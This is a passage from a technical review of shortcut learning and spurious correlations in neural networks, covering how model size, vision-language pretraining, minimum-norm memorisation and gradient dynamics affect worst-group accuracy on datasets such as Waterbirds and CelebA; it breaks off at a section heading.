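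The best-known disagreement is between the 2020 paper and Pham and colleagues, but their results are mostly compatible. The 2020 paper found that increasing model size is harmful with reweighting, while Pham and colleagues found that it is harmless without reweighting. When they both used ERM on similar models, they found worst-group errors of roughly 45% to 50% or more that hardly depended on size.

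The 2020 paper and LaBonte and colleagues also conflict less than they appear to, because their training objectives differ so much. Balancing CelebA's classes by discarding data raises blond men from 0.85% of the training set to about 2.9%, while reweighting by group raises their share of the loss to 25%. LaBonte and colleagues also used pretrained weights and a different architecture, so these two studies can't show which change removed the harm from larger models.

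CivilComments is stronger evidence against the claim that size is harmless under ERM. Pham and colleagues did not test that dataset, and LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models did worse on it without balancing. The claim therefore holds for the datasets in the 2021 study but not for every dataset. On MultiNLI, the two studies agree that larger pretrained models do better. Its three labels are about equally common, so its classes are already balanced under plain ERM.

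Results on CelebA conflict. Pham and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size in ResNets, VGG networks or MobileNets. LaBonte and colleagues also saw none in ResNets, but they did see one in two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin Transformer. Newer architectures may provide better features for this task. Noise could also account for some of the difference, since a change of a few points is within the error for a group of 180 men.

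Neither later study gave the groups equal weight and trained the model until it fit all the training data, the condition in which the harm appeared. The 2020 result therefore still stands for reweighted models with little regularisation. Neither later study shows that a developer who has group labels can reweight a large pretrained network without causing the same harm.

### Vision-language models

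All the models so far learned hair colour from CelebA's labels. A vision-language model such as CLIP can attempt the task without them. It learns from pairs of images and captions from the web to represent an image and a fitting description with similar lists of numbers. In zero-shot classification, a user compares a new photograph with phrases describing blond and other hair, and takes the closest match. The rarity of blond men in CelebA does not directly affect this method, and any shortcut comes mainly from the web data.

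In July 2026 Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet for general accuracy, CelebA, and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can point to the wrong type of car. Across all the models, the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. For worst-group accuracy it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one.)

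The CelebA figure looks like good news for scale, but larger models also tend to have more and better training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out eleven series in which the size of the image network changed while the model family, training data, image resolution and patch size stayed the same. Comparing every pair of sizes within a series gave 26 comparisons:

| Benchmark | Average change from a larger model | Comparisons where the larger model did better |
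|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 of 26 |

The benefit on CelebA disappears when the data are held fixed. The small negative average should not count as harm, because half a percentage point is about one man in 180 and the comparisons within a series overlap.

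On UrbanCars, the effect of scaling on worst-group accuracy varied widely and depended on the model family. Sarridis and colleagues should therefore have been more cautious in using the average to say that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy. In all five series of SigLIP models (a family from Google), the largest model did worse than the smallest, in one case by 32 points. Of the other six series, the largest model did better than the smallest in four, the same in one, and worse by more than 45 points in one.

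On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for pictures where both the background and the object matched the type of car, but only 0.16 for pictures where both conflicted with it. Larger models thus improved more consistently on the easy pictures than on the ones that test for shortcuts.

The amount of training data was a steadier predictor, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also stress curation, which means filtering web data for quality. On UrbanCars, models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But those models also differed in architecture, and the same two datasets gave nearly equal results on CelebA's hair-colour task, at 78.0% and 77.7%.

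Even so, the best of the 194 models reached 89.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without training on the task, while the ResNet50 trained on CelebA with ERM reached 41.1%. Broad pretraining can evidently produce a model that depends much less on gender for this task. Within a given family and dataset, extra parameters do not seem to explain the reduced dependence.

An earlier study, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion about larger models. The researchers collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. For each animal, they kept one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. They then measured how much less accurate other models were on the second background than on the first.

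Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion web images, the loss in accuracy shrank from 20.0 points in a fairly small model to 10.6 in the largest. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more robust and that more data alone does not help, nearly the opposite of what Sarridis and colleagues found.

The underlying error rates put that conclusion in doubt. The smaller model misclassified 26.8% of the pictures with easy backgrounds and 46.8% of those with hard ones. The largest model misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%, about half as many in each case. The error rate on hard backgrounds was 1.7 times the rate on easy ones for the smaller model and 1.9 times for the largest. The largest model is plainly better at recognising animals, but these figures do not show that it depends less on the background.

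Wang and colleagues also chose the backgrounds based on where one small CLIP model failed. This probably favours models that resemble it less, although they left its architecture and its training data out of the comparison of sizes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop on this benchmark to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar species, rather than to the background.

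*From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were better at distinguishing true members of a class from pictures that only contained a spurious cue. They were also better at distinguishing class members from pictures of unrelated classes, so the first result, too, could reflect general improvement.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious correlations drawn from realistic questions about images, and found that even the strongest models of the time also often relied on the misleading cue.

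For text, the most direct comparisons of size are still those with BERT, which is tiny by current standards. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared 31 language models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of the problems. It attributes this to over-long answers, which is a different fault from relying on a spurious attribute.

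## Why a network that can memorise prefers the spurious attribute

The large reweighted models of 2020 seem to have relied on the spurious attribute and memorised the rare groups, although they could have used the core feature, as the small models mostly did. To find out why, Sagawa and colleagues first studied simulated data and then a linear model simple enough for a proof.

### A simulation with known ingredients

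The synthetic training set had 3,000 points, each with a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The two agreed in 90% of the points, which made up the majority groups. Each point had 100 core features, each equal to $y$ plus random noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to $a$ plus random noise of variance 1. The model was a reweighted logistic regression on random features, as in the Waterbirds experiment.

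The results resembled those on photographs. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit its training data. As the models grew, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, while average error fell. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, although they fitted every training point in both.

The simulated groups differ only in their combination of $y$ and $a$, so unequal label noise or unusually difficult pictures cannot be the cause. To confirm that the spurious features were responsible, Sagawa and colleagues replaced them with noise centred on zero. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error.

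They also varied two properties of the data, the majority fraction and the spurious-core information ratio. Increasing model size hurt worst-group performance more when the majority fraction was higher, and with equal groups the large models did better on the worst group than any small one. The spurious-core information ratio is the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features, and it was 100 in the main simulation. They changed it by making the spurious features more or less noisy. The small models were hardly affected, but the large ones did worse as the ratio rose. Small models had the advantage only when the ratio was high enough, and never when it was below 1.

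Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that a network prefers the spurious attribute because training favours the solution with less to memorise. The average of a point's 100 core features equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1, so its sign is wrong for about 16% of points, or 476 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious features gives $a$ almost without error, and $a$ differs from $y$ in only 300 points. A model that has to fit every training point can therefore use the core features and memorise about 476 points, or use the spurious features and memorise 300. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious features would leave 1,500 points to memorise, so using the core features would require less memorisation.

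### Why zero training error leads to the smallest weights

A count of points is only a rough guide, because nothing in the training procedure counts memorised points. To make the idea exact, Sagawa and colleagues set up a linear model with explicit features for memorising. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

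The noise features carry no information about $y$ or $a$. Dividing their variance by $N$ keeps the squared length of each point's noise vector close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, however many noise features there are. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two points are almost perpendicular.

The model has a weight for each feature and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its margin on a training point is $y(w\cdot x)$, which is positive if the prediction is right. With far more noise features than training points, many choices of $w$ classify every training point correctly, so we need to know which of them training produces.

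Logistic loss alone has no minimum once every margin is positive, because doubling all the weights always lowers the loss further. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, let $\lambda$ shrink towards zero, and keep only the direction of the solution. As the weights grow, the loss on each point approaches $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the points with the smallest margin dominate the total. For weights of a given size, the best direction is then the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, which is called the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent without the penalty approaches the same direction if it runs long enough. Fixed group weights in the loss do not change this direction, so the argument applies to both reweighted training and ERM once the model can fit every training point.

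Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant leaves all predictions unchanged. We can therefore rescale the maximum-margin classifier until its smallest margin equals 1. The larger the margin was at unit length, the less rescaling this takes, so the classifier is also the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y^{(i)}\,(w\cdot x^{(i)}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training point } i.$$

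A model that meets all these constraints is called a separator, and training picks the separator with the smallest norm.

### What memorising costs

The noise weights of this solution are a combination of the training points' own noise vectors, $w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$. Because these vectors are almost perpendicular, the coefficient $\alpha^{(i)}$ adds about $\alpha^{(i)}\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the score of point $i$ and almost nothing to the score of any other point, training or new. The model can therefore memorise a point by giving it a large coefficient. In their proof, Sagawa and colleagues count a point as memorised when its noise features supply at least nine tenths of the required margin.

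Suppose the core and spurious features leave point $i$ short of the required margin by

$$h_i = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - y^{(i)}(w_{\text{core}}x^{(i)}_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}x^{(i)}_{\text{spu}})\big).$$

The noise features have to supply the missing $h_i$, which takes a coefficient of size $h_i/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and adds $h_i^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, the total is

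$$\|w\|^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2 .$$

Unlike the first two terms, the sum grows with the number of training points. So in a large dataset, the smallest-norm separator is essentially the one that minimises the sum of squared shortfalls the noise features must cover.

Two propositions compare the extreme choices. Proposition 1 bounds the norm of a separator that ignores the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues construct one with a spurious weight of 1.3125, enough to give every majority point its margin without memorising. On minority points the spurious feature has the wrong sign, so the noise features have to overcome it, and they add 2.61 to the margin of each. The squared norm is then about

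$$1.72 + 6.8\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

which depends on the number of minority points but not on the number of majority points.

Proposition 2 covers every separator that ignores the spurious feature. The core feature is noisy in all groups, so a constant fraction of all $n$ points fall well short of the margin. The separator's squared norm is therefore at least a constant times $n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. If minority points are rare enough, the separator that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

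### A worked example

The trade-off can be calculated exactly if the noise vectors are perpendicular, the spurious feature has no noise, the core noise variance is 1, and there are so many points that the first two terms of the norm are negligible. These values are close to those of the simulation, where the averaged core features have variance 1 and the averaged spurious features 0.01. Here $m$ is the share of minority points, and the norm per training point is in units of $1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

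With only a spurious weight $u$ between 0 and 1, majority points fall short by $1-u$ and minority points by $1+u$. The cost is

$$(1-m)(1-u)^2 + m(1+u)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = 1-2m$. The shortfalls are then $2m$ and $2(1-m)$, and the cost is $4m^2(1-m) + 4m(1-m)^2 = 4m(1-m)$.

With only a core weight $c$, the margin of a point in any group is $c(1+z)$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. The cost is the average of $\max(0, 1-c(1+z))^2$, which equals

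$$\big[(1-c)^2 + c^2\big]\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1-c}{c}\right) + c(1-c)\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{1-c}{c}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. It is smallest at $c \approx 0.68$, where it is 0.462 whatever the value of $m$.

The two strategies are equally demanding when $4m(1-m) = 0.462$, or $m \approx 13.3\%$. Below that share, using only the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions is less demanding than using only the core feature, and above it the reverse is true.

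The true smallest-norm separator can use both features. Whenever the groups are unequal, minimising over $c$ and $u$ together gives a smaller norm than using either feature alone. The noise features contribute nothing on a new minority point, so the model misclassifies it when $c(1+z) < u$, which happens with probability $\Phi((u-c)/c)$.

| Minority share | Cost, spurious only | Cost, core only | Cost, best mix | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority test error |
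|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0 | 16% |

The spurious weight shrinks gradually as minority points become more common, and it reaches zero only when the groups are equal in size. At a minority share of 25%, the spurious-only solution is much less favourable than the core-only one, yet the best mix of the two still makes twice as many mistakes on minority points as a model that uses only the core feature. The error on minority points happens to cross 50% at a share of about 13%, but the weight doesn't change suddenly there.

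At 10%, the predicted error of 58% is close to the 55% at which the simulation levelled off. The agreement is partly luck, because the simulation used random features and a finite training set, but it suggests that the linear account includes the right factors.

### Theorem 1

The general result, Theorem 1, holds for any separator that training might choose, including mixtures. Under the theorem, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group test error of at least 2/3 with high probability if the data meet five conditions and $N$ is large enough.

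| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| $p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}$ | At least 2,000 majority points for every minority point |
| $n_{\min} \ge 100$ | At least 100 minority points |
| $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$ | The core feature alone is wrong at least 16% of the time |
| $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}$ | The spurious feature is almost free of noise |
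| $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$ | Memorising is expensive enough for the other features to be worth using |

For comparison, the theorem also covers a reweighted model with no noise features ($N=0$), a majority fraction of $1-\tfrac{1}{2001}$, core variance 1, a noiseless spurious feature and unlimited data. Its worst-group error is below 1/4. Reweighting makes the four groups count equally, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label and its weight is zero. The model then uses only the core feature, which gives an error of 16%.

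The proof of the first part compares the solution that training picks with the separator in Proposition 1, whose norm it cannot exceed. Each memorised majority point adds at least about $0.81/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm, so the solution can memorise at most about 8.4 majority points per minority point. At a ratio of 2,000 majority points to one minority point, that is less than one majority point in 200.

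Such a model has to rely on the spurious feature, because the core feature alone would leave far more majority points to memorise. For majority points the two weights work together, and for minority points they work against each other. Writing $\delta$ for the fraction of majority points that the model memorises, and leaving out some small constants, Sagawa and colleagues obtain

$$\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}) \;\ge\; -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}.$$

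$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A $\delta$ of 0.006, which allows for those constants, corresponds to −2.51 standard deviations. With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, the second term must be at least 0.51, which corresponds to an error rate above 2/3.

The proof requires at least 200,000 majority points, more than all the training pictures in CelebA. It also requires the noise vectors of any two points to overlap by no more than $1/n^6$ of their squared length. That takes on the order of $n^{12}$ noise features, or more than $10^{63}$ for a dataset of that size. The proof's bounds guarantee even an error above 50% only if fewer than roughly one in 400 points belong to the minority, whereas one in 20 training pictures in Waterbirds breaks the correlation.

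These numbers come from a proof designed to be simple rather than tight. The simulation and the worked example show the same failure when one point in ten is a minority point, so the mechanism does not depend on such extreme values. But the theorem gives no guarantee for the datasets where researchers observed the problem.

### When the core feature is not noisy

A more serious objection is to the assumption that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. People can tell a gull from a sparrow in almost any photograph, so the bird determines the label at least as reliably as the background does. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption need not hold. They suggest that a classifier using the core feature might instead be accurate but more complex, with a larger norm, so training would not select it.

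*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks where the core features perfectly determine the label. The best predictor for the training data then doesn't need the shortcut, and it remains the best after the correlation changes. Ordinary training still produces models that rely on the shortcut, even when the shortcut predicts the label less well, and the paper attributes this to margin maximisation.

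This can happen because the norm includes the squared weights of the core and spurious features, which the worked example neglected. If a feature takes larger values, a smaller weight is enough to reach the required margin, so the squared norm is lower.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which this effect is strong. The core and spurious features have the same low relative noise, and the core feature alone would misclassify only about one point in $10^{11}$, so a model that used it would have nothing to memorise. But the spurious feature is four times as large, so it needs a weight of about 1/4, which adds about 1/16 to the squared norm. The core feature needs a weight of about 1, which adds about 1. The 1,200 noise features are larger still, so correcting a minority point that the spurious feature gets wrong adds less than 1/1000. The ERM model they trained used the spurious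 feature for the majority and memorised the minority.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem for a similar model, as the dataset grows and the penalty on the weights shrinks. Without example-specific noise, the trained model relies only on the core feature and classifies new examples correctly. With many noise features and a spurious feature whose scale is large enough, it predicts the spurious attribute instead of the label. The attribute has to agree with the label in only 50.1% of the training examples, compared with 99.95% in the 2020 theorem. In this setting, a spurious correlation does lasting harm only if the model can also memorise, because otherwise the minority examples keep the loss high until the model stops relying on the spurious feature.

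Bombari and Mondelli reach a related conclusion for regression with a penalty on large weights. They link a spurious feature's simplicity to how much it varies along its dominant direction, which plays the same role as numerical scale. They prove that the penalty strength that minimises average test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and grows with the penalty. Some reliance on the feature is useful when the test data have the same correlation as the training data, which fits the fall in average error as models grow.

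The original assumption about noise is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The outcome depends on which solution has the smallest norm, and relying on the spurious feature can give a smaller norm because that feature is less noisy, has a larger scale, or both. This makes the argument more general but harder to test, since nobody can tell from a photograph how large a weight a network would need to give the hair or the background.

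### Groups that are not symmetric

The theory also assumes two majority groups of equal size and two minority groups of equal size. Waterbirds departs somewhat from this assumption, and CelebA, whose largest group is non-blond women, departs from it much more.

The method of the worked example gives an idea of how much this matters. Let a model use only the attribute, without noise, and a constant term. It can then assign one score to each attribute value. If a share $p$ of the examples with that value belong to one class, covering their shortfalls costs $4p(1-p)$ per example, by the same calculation as before. Averaging over both values gives the cost for the dataset:

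| Training set | Cost with a constant only | Cost with the attribute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.71 | 0.18 | 75% |
| CelebA | 0.51 | 0.46 | 9% |

This argument explains the Waterbirds results much better than the CelebA ones. A Waterbirds model that uses the background has three quarters fewer examples to memorise. Using gender saves a CelebA model very little memorising, because most women, like most men, are not blond. On CelebA, the solution with the smallest norm therefore has to use hair, with gender only as a supplement. Memorising the exceptions is still easy, as there are only 1,387 blond men. But it is far from obvious that such a solution would misclassify more than 60% of new blond men, as the wide networks did.

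### From linear models to deep networks

The Waterbirds experiment is also closer to the theory because its model was a linear classifier on fixed features, so the maximum-margin result applies to it almost directly. The CelebA networks were deep and learned their own features. A deep network has no separate list of noise features, and the norm of its weights does not split neatly into a part for hair and a part for memorising. For such networks the linear model is an analogy, supported by the similar curves that both produce.

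Proofs have since moved beyond linear models, but they address a different question. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes its result as the first complete theoretical account of how a two-layer network learns a spurious feature. The proof assumes online training, where every step uses new examples. The network therefore has nothing to gain from memorising, so the result concerns how fast it learns each feature.

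### Evidence that networks memorise minority examples

Despite its limits, the proof predicts that real networks should memorise minority examples more than majority ones. Sagawa and colleagues had only indirect evidence of this, from zero training error and high test error on the smallest groups. Later work measured memorisation more directly.

Bayat and colleagues measured memorisation by training one model with a given example and one without it, then comparing the probability each gives to the example's correct label. If the probability is much lower without the example, the model trained on it had memorised it. Retraining for every example would take too long, so they approximated this score. On Waterbirds, models trained with ERM had higher scores for the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. Bayat and colleagues' own training method gives more emphasis to examples that a model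 gets wrong when it has not trained on them. This method brought the scores of the majority and minority groups close together and raised worst-group accuracy.

A high score does not by itself show that the spurious attribute caused the memorising. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so leaving one out removes almost 2% of that group's examples. Rare examples would tend to have higher scores even if the model used only the birds' features.

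Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that scores based on the training loss mainly reflect the spurious feature. In their Waterbirds examples, a picture's difficulty score changed considerably when they removed the backgrounds from the dataset. A common-looking bird on the wrong background can count as harder than an unusual bird on the right one. These scores therefore show that the model relies on the background, but are a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is to recognise.

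You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where in the network memorising happens. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, then zeroed up to three of its channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature). Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on minority groups, against about 2 points on majority groups. Minority test accuracy stayed comparatively stable, which suggests that the channels held information about particular training images.

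However, the network in this experiment had not memorised much. Its training accuracy was only 48% for landbirds on water and 70% for waterbirds on land. It probably classified many minority pictures by a small margin, and any disturbance changes such predictions first. The experiment is compatible with memorisation in a few channels but does not rule out this simpler explanation.

Privacy research provides another kind of evidence through membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to work out whether a particular example was in its training set. Memorised examples are easier to identify. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) ran such attacks on ERM models and compared the groups. On Waterbirds, the attack was set to raise a false alarm on about 3% of pictures outside the training set. It identified 31% of the training pictures in the most exposed minority group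 but only 3% in a majority group, which is no better than chance. On CelebA, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 4.6% of the training pictures in the most exposed group and 0.27% in the least exposed.

The gap was smaller on the two text datasets and absent on a set of satellite images with 62 classes. When the researchers merged those classes into four, the gap appeared there too, mainly because the other groups became harder to identify.

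In the same study, group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group, and last-layer retraining both reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, but the attacks succeeded about as often as before. Memorisation scores on Waterbirds barely changed after last-layer retraining, and for minority groups they were higher with group DRO than with ERM. A network can therefore memorise its minority examples and still classify new ones fairly well.

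The linear account allows for part of this. In the worked example, the model with equal groups ignores the spurious feature but still covers shortfalls with its noise weights. It does so using 0.46 per point, twice as much as the harmful model at a minority share of 10%. Memorising does damage when it replaces the core feature, and the total amount of memorising matters less. But the linear account also predicts that a model which stops using the spurious feature will memorise all groups equally, and neither remedy produced that result.

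Bayat and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful memorising in a small regression task with noisy targets. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used those features only to fit the noise, so it still predicted well on new inputs. When the same features were ten times stronger, the model learned the curve only partly and used them to fit the rest of the data. Stronger features let the model memorise with a smaller weight norm, which leaves less pressure to learn anything else.

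## How gradient descent learns the easier attribute first

The minimum-norm argument concerns where training ends up if it runs long enough. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the result can depend on the order in which the network learned its features. The second explanation of shortcut reliance is that the network learns the easier feature first, which slows its learning of the harder one.

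The idea comes mainly from two earlier ones, simplicity bias and gradient starvation. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated simplicity bias in 2020. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that work showed small networks relying heavily on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicted the label equally well or slightly better. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues proposed gradient starvation, also in 2020, in which features learned early remove the training signal that the network needs to learn the rest.

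### How fitted examples slow the core feature

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and every training example contributes to the adjustment. Under the logistic loss, the contribution of an example with margin $\gamma$ is scaled by a factor of $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no influence.

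Suppose a spurious attribute disagrees with the label in a minority of examples, a share $m$ of the data, and a core feature always agrees with it. If the network has learned only the attribute, its logistic loss is lowest when majority examples have a margin of $\log\frac{1-m}{m}$ and minority examples have a margin of $-\log\frac{1-m}{m}$. Each majority example then has weight $m$ in the gradient, and each minority example has weight $1-m$. Since the majority makes up a share $1-m$ of the data and the minority a share $m$, each group has a total weight of $m(1-m)$.

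These contributions point in opposite directions for the attribute's weight and cancel, so that weight stops growing. For the core feature's weight, they add up to $2m(1-m)$, compared with 1/2 when the network has learned nothing. The gradient on the core feature's weight is therefore $4m(1-m)$ times what it would be without the attribute. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives this factor for small networks.

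| Minority share | Majority margin | Remaining pull towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% |

The pull is weaker but never zero, so the network should still learn the core feature, but later. Qiu and colleagues found this delay in simulations in which both features were parities. A parity is 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of chosen bits equal −1. At the start of training, the gradient for a parity shrinks exponentially with the number of chosen bits, so a network learns a 4-bit spurious parity long before a 10-bit core one. With fresh data at every step, the network eventually learned the core parity completely, even when the spurious one agreed with it 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

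Besides complexity, a feature's strength also affects how early a network learns it. Fazla and Hashemi prove that, in a network that behaves almost linearly during training, the spurious feature grows faster early on if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$. Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the correlation. When 95% of examples follow it, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to grow faster early on.

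A network doesn't always learn one feature before the other, though. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the parities with functions that a network can learn piece by piece, it learned parts of both at the same time. This is a problem for methods that use a network's early errors to find minority examples.

### The XOR proof

Qiu and colleagues analysed separate moments of training under simplifying assumptions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analysed the whole of training on one small problem. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious attribute and equals the label except in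 a share $m$ of inputs. The remaining numbers are random.

The network has one hidden layer, and each training step uses a fresh batch of inputs. In the first phase, each neuron's incoming weight on the third number quickly takes the same sign as the neuron's outgoing weight. These weights reinforce each other, so the spurious weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but they start with a disadvantage of roughly $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction for almost any input is the third number.

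The second phase takes up most of training. Majority examples now have positive margins of average size $\gamma$, and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. With a learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the steps), each step changes the spurious weight $w$ by roughly

$$\eta\, w\left(1-m-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right).$$

The bracket shrinks as $\gamma$ grows and reaches zero at $\gamma=\log\frac{1-m}{m}$, the majority margin in the table above. A factor of about $e^{-\gamma}$ also slows the growth of the XOR weights. When the network has trained on as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the third number, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows.

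That result requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$. For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer a calculation for a single idealised neuron, along with simulations. In their simulations with 100 inputs, when the minority was large enough, the spurious weights grew past the balance point and then shrank. Several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature.

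In the idealised calculation, the XOR weight starts at a small value $w_0$ and overtakes the spurious weight after a time of

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2m(1-m)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-m}{m},$$

where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With $w_0 = 0.001$ and the learning rate of 0.05 from the simulations, this takes about 370 steps for a minority share of 10%, 1,700 for 1% and 11,400 for 0.1%. Whether the shortcut looks permanent can thus depend on when training stops. The calculation ignores the other neurons, however, and a proof for a whole network with a fixed minority share is still missing.

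### Early stopping and penalties in regression

A spurious feature does not even have to be easier than the core feature to gain weight early. Take the regression example from the section on model size, in which the core and spurious variables have correlation $\alpha$ and their correct coefficients are 1 and 0. If gradient descent starts from zero and has unlimited data, the coefficients at time $t$ are

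$$w_{\text{core}} = 1-\tfrac12\big(e^{-(1-\alpha)t}+e^{-(1+\alpha)t}\big), \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \tfrac12\big(e^{-(1-\alpha)t}-e^{-(1+\alpha)t}\big).$$

For $\alpha=0.9$, the core and spurious coefficients are 0.55 and 0.40 at $t=1.6$, 0.82 and 0.18 at $t=10$, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at $t=50$. The sum of the two variables varies much more than their difference, so gradient descent fits the sum 19 times as fast. It therefore gives both variables nearly equal weight at first and shifts the weight to the core variable only later.

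Stopping early therefore acts much like a penalty on large coefficients, as Bombari and Mondelli mention in their conclusion. Their results on penalties suggest why a developer might stop early anyway. With limited data, a moderate penalty keeps the model from fitting noise, so average test loss falls while reliance on the spurious part rises. A very strong penalty shrinks every prediction, which brings reliance back towards zero but makes the test loss much worse. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss still leaves some reliance, assuming that the examples far outnumber the inputs and that the core inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance.

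They also tested their measure of simplicity, the variation along a feature's dominant direction, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. When they spread the backgrounds' variation more evenly over all directions, the model relied less on the background, but its average test loss increased.

Unpenalised linear regression eventually drops the spurious variable, but the study's two-layer neural networks still clearly relied on it even with almost no penalty. This matches the study's theorem on random features, that a very large model behaves as if it had a penalty. Training such models for longer does not necessarily remove the shortcut.

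### Larger learning rates

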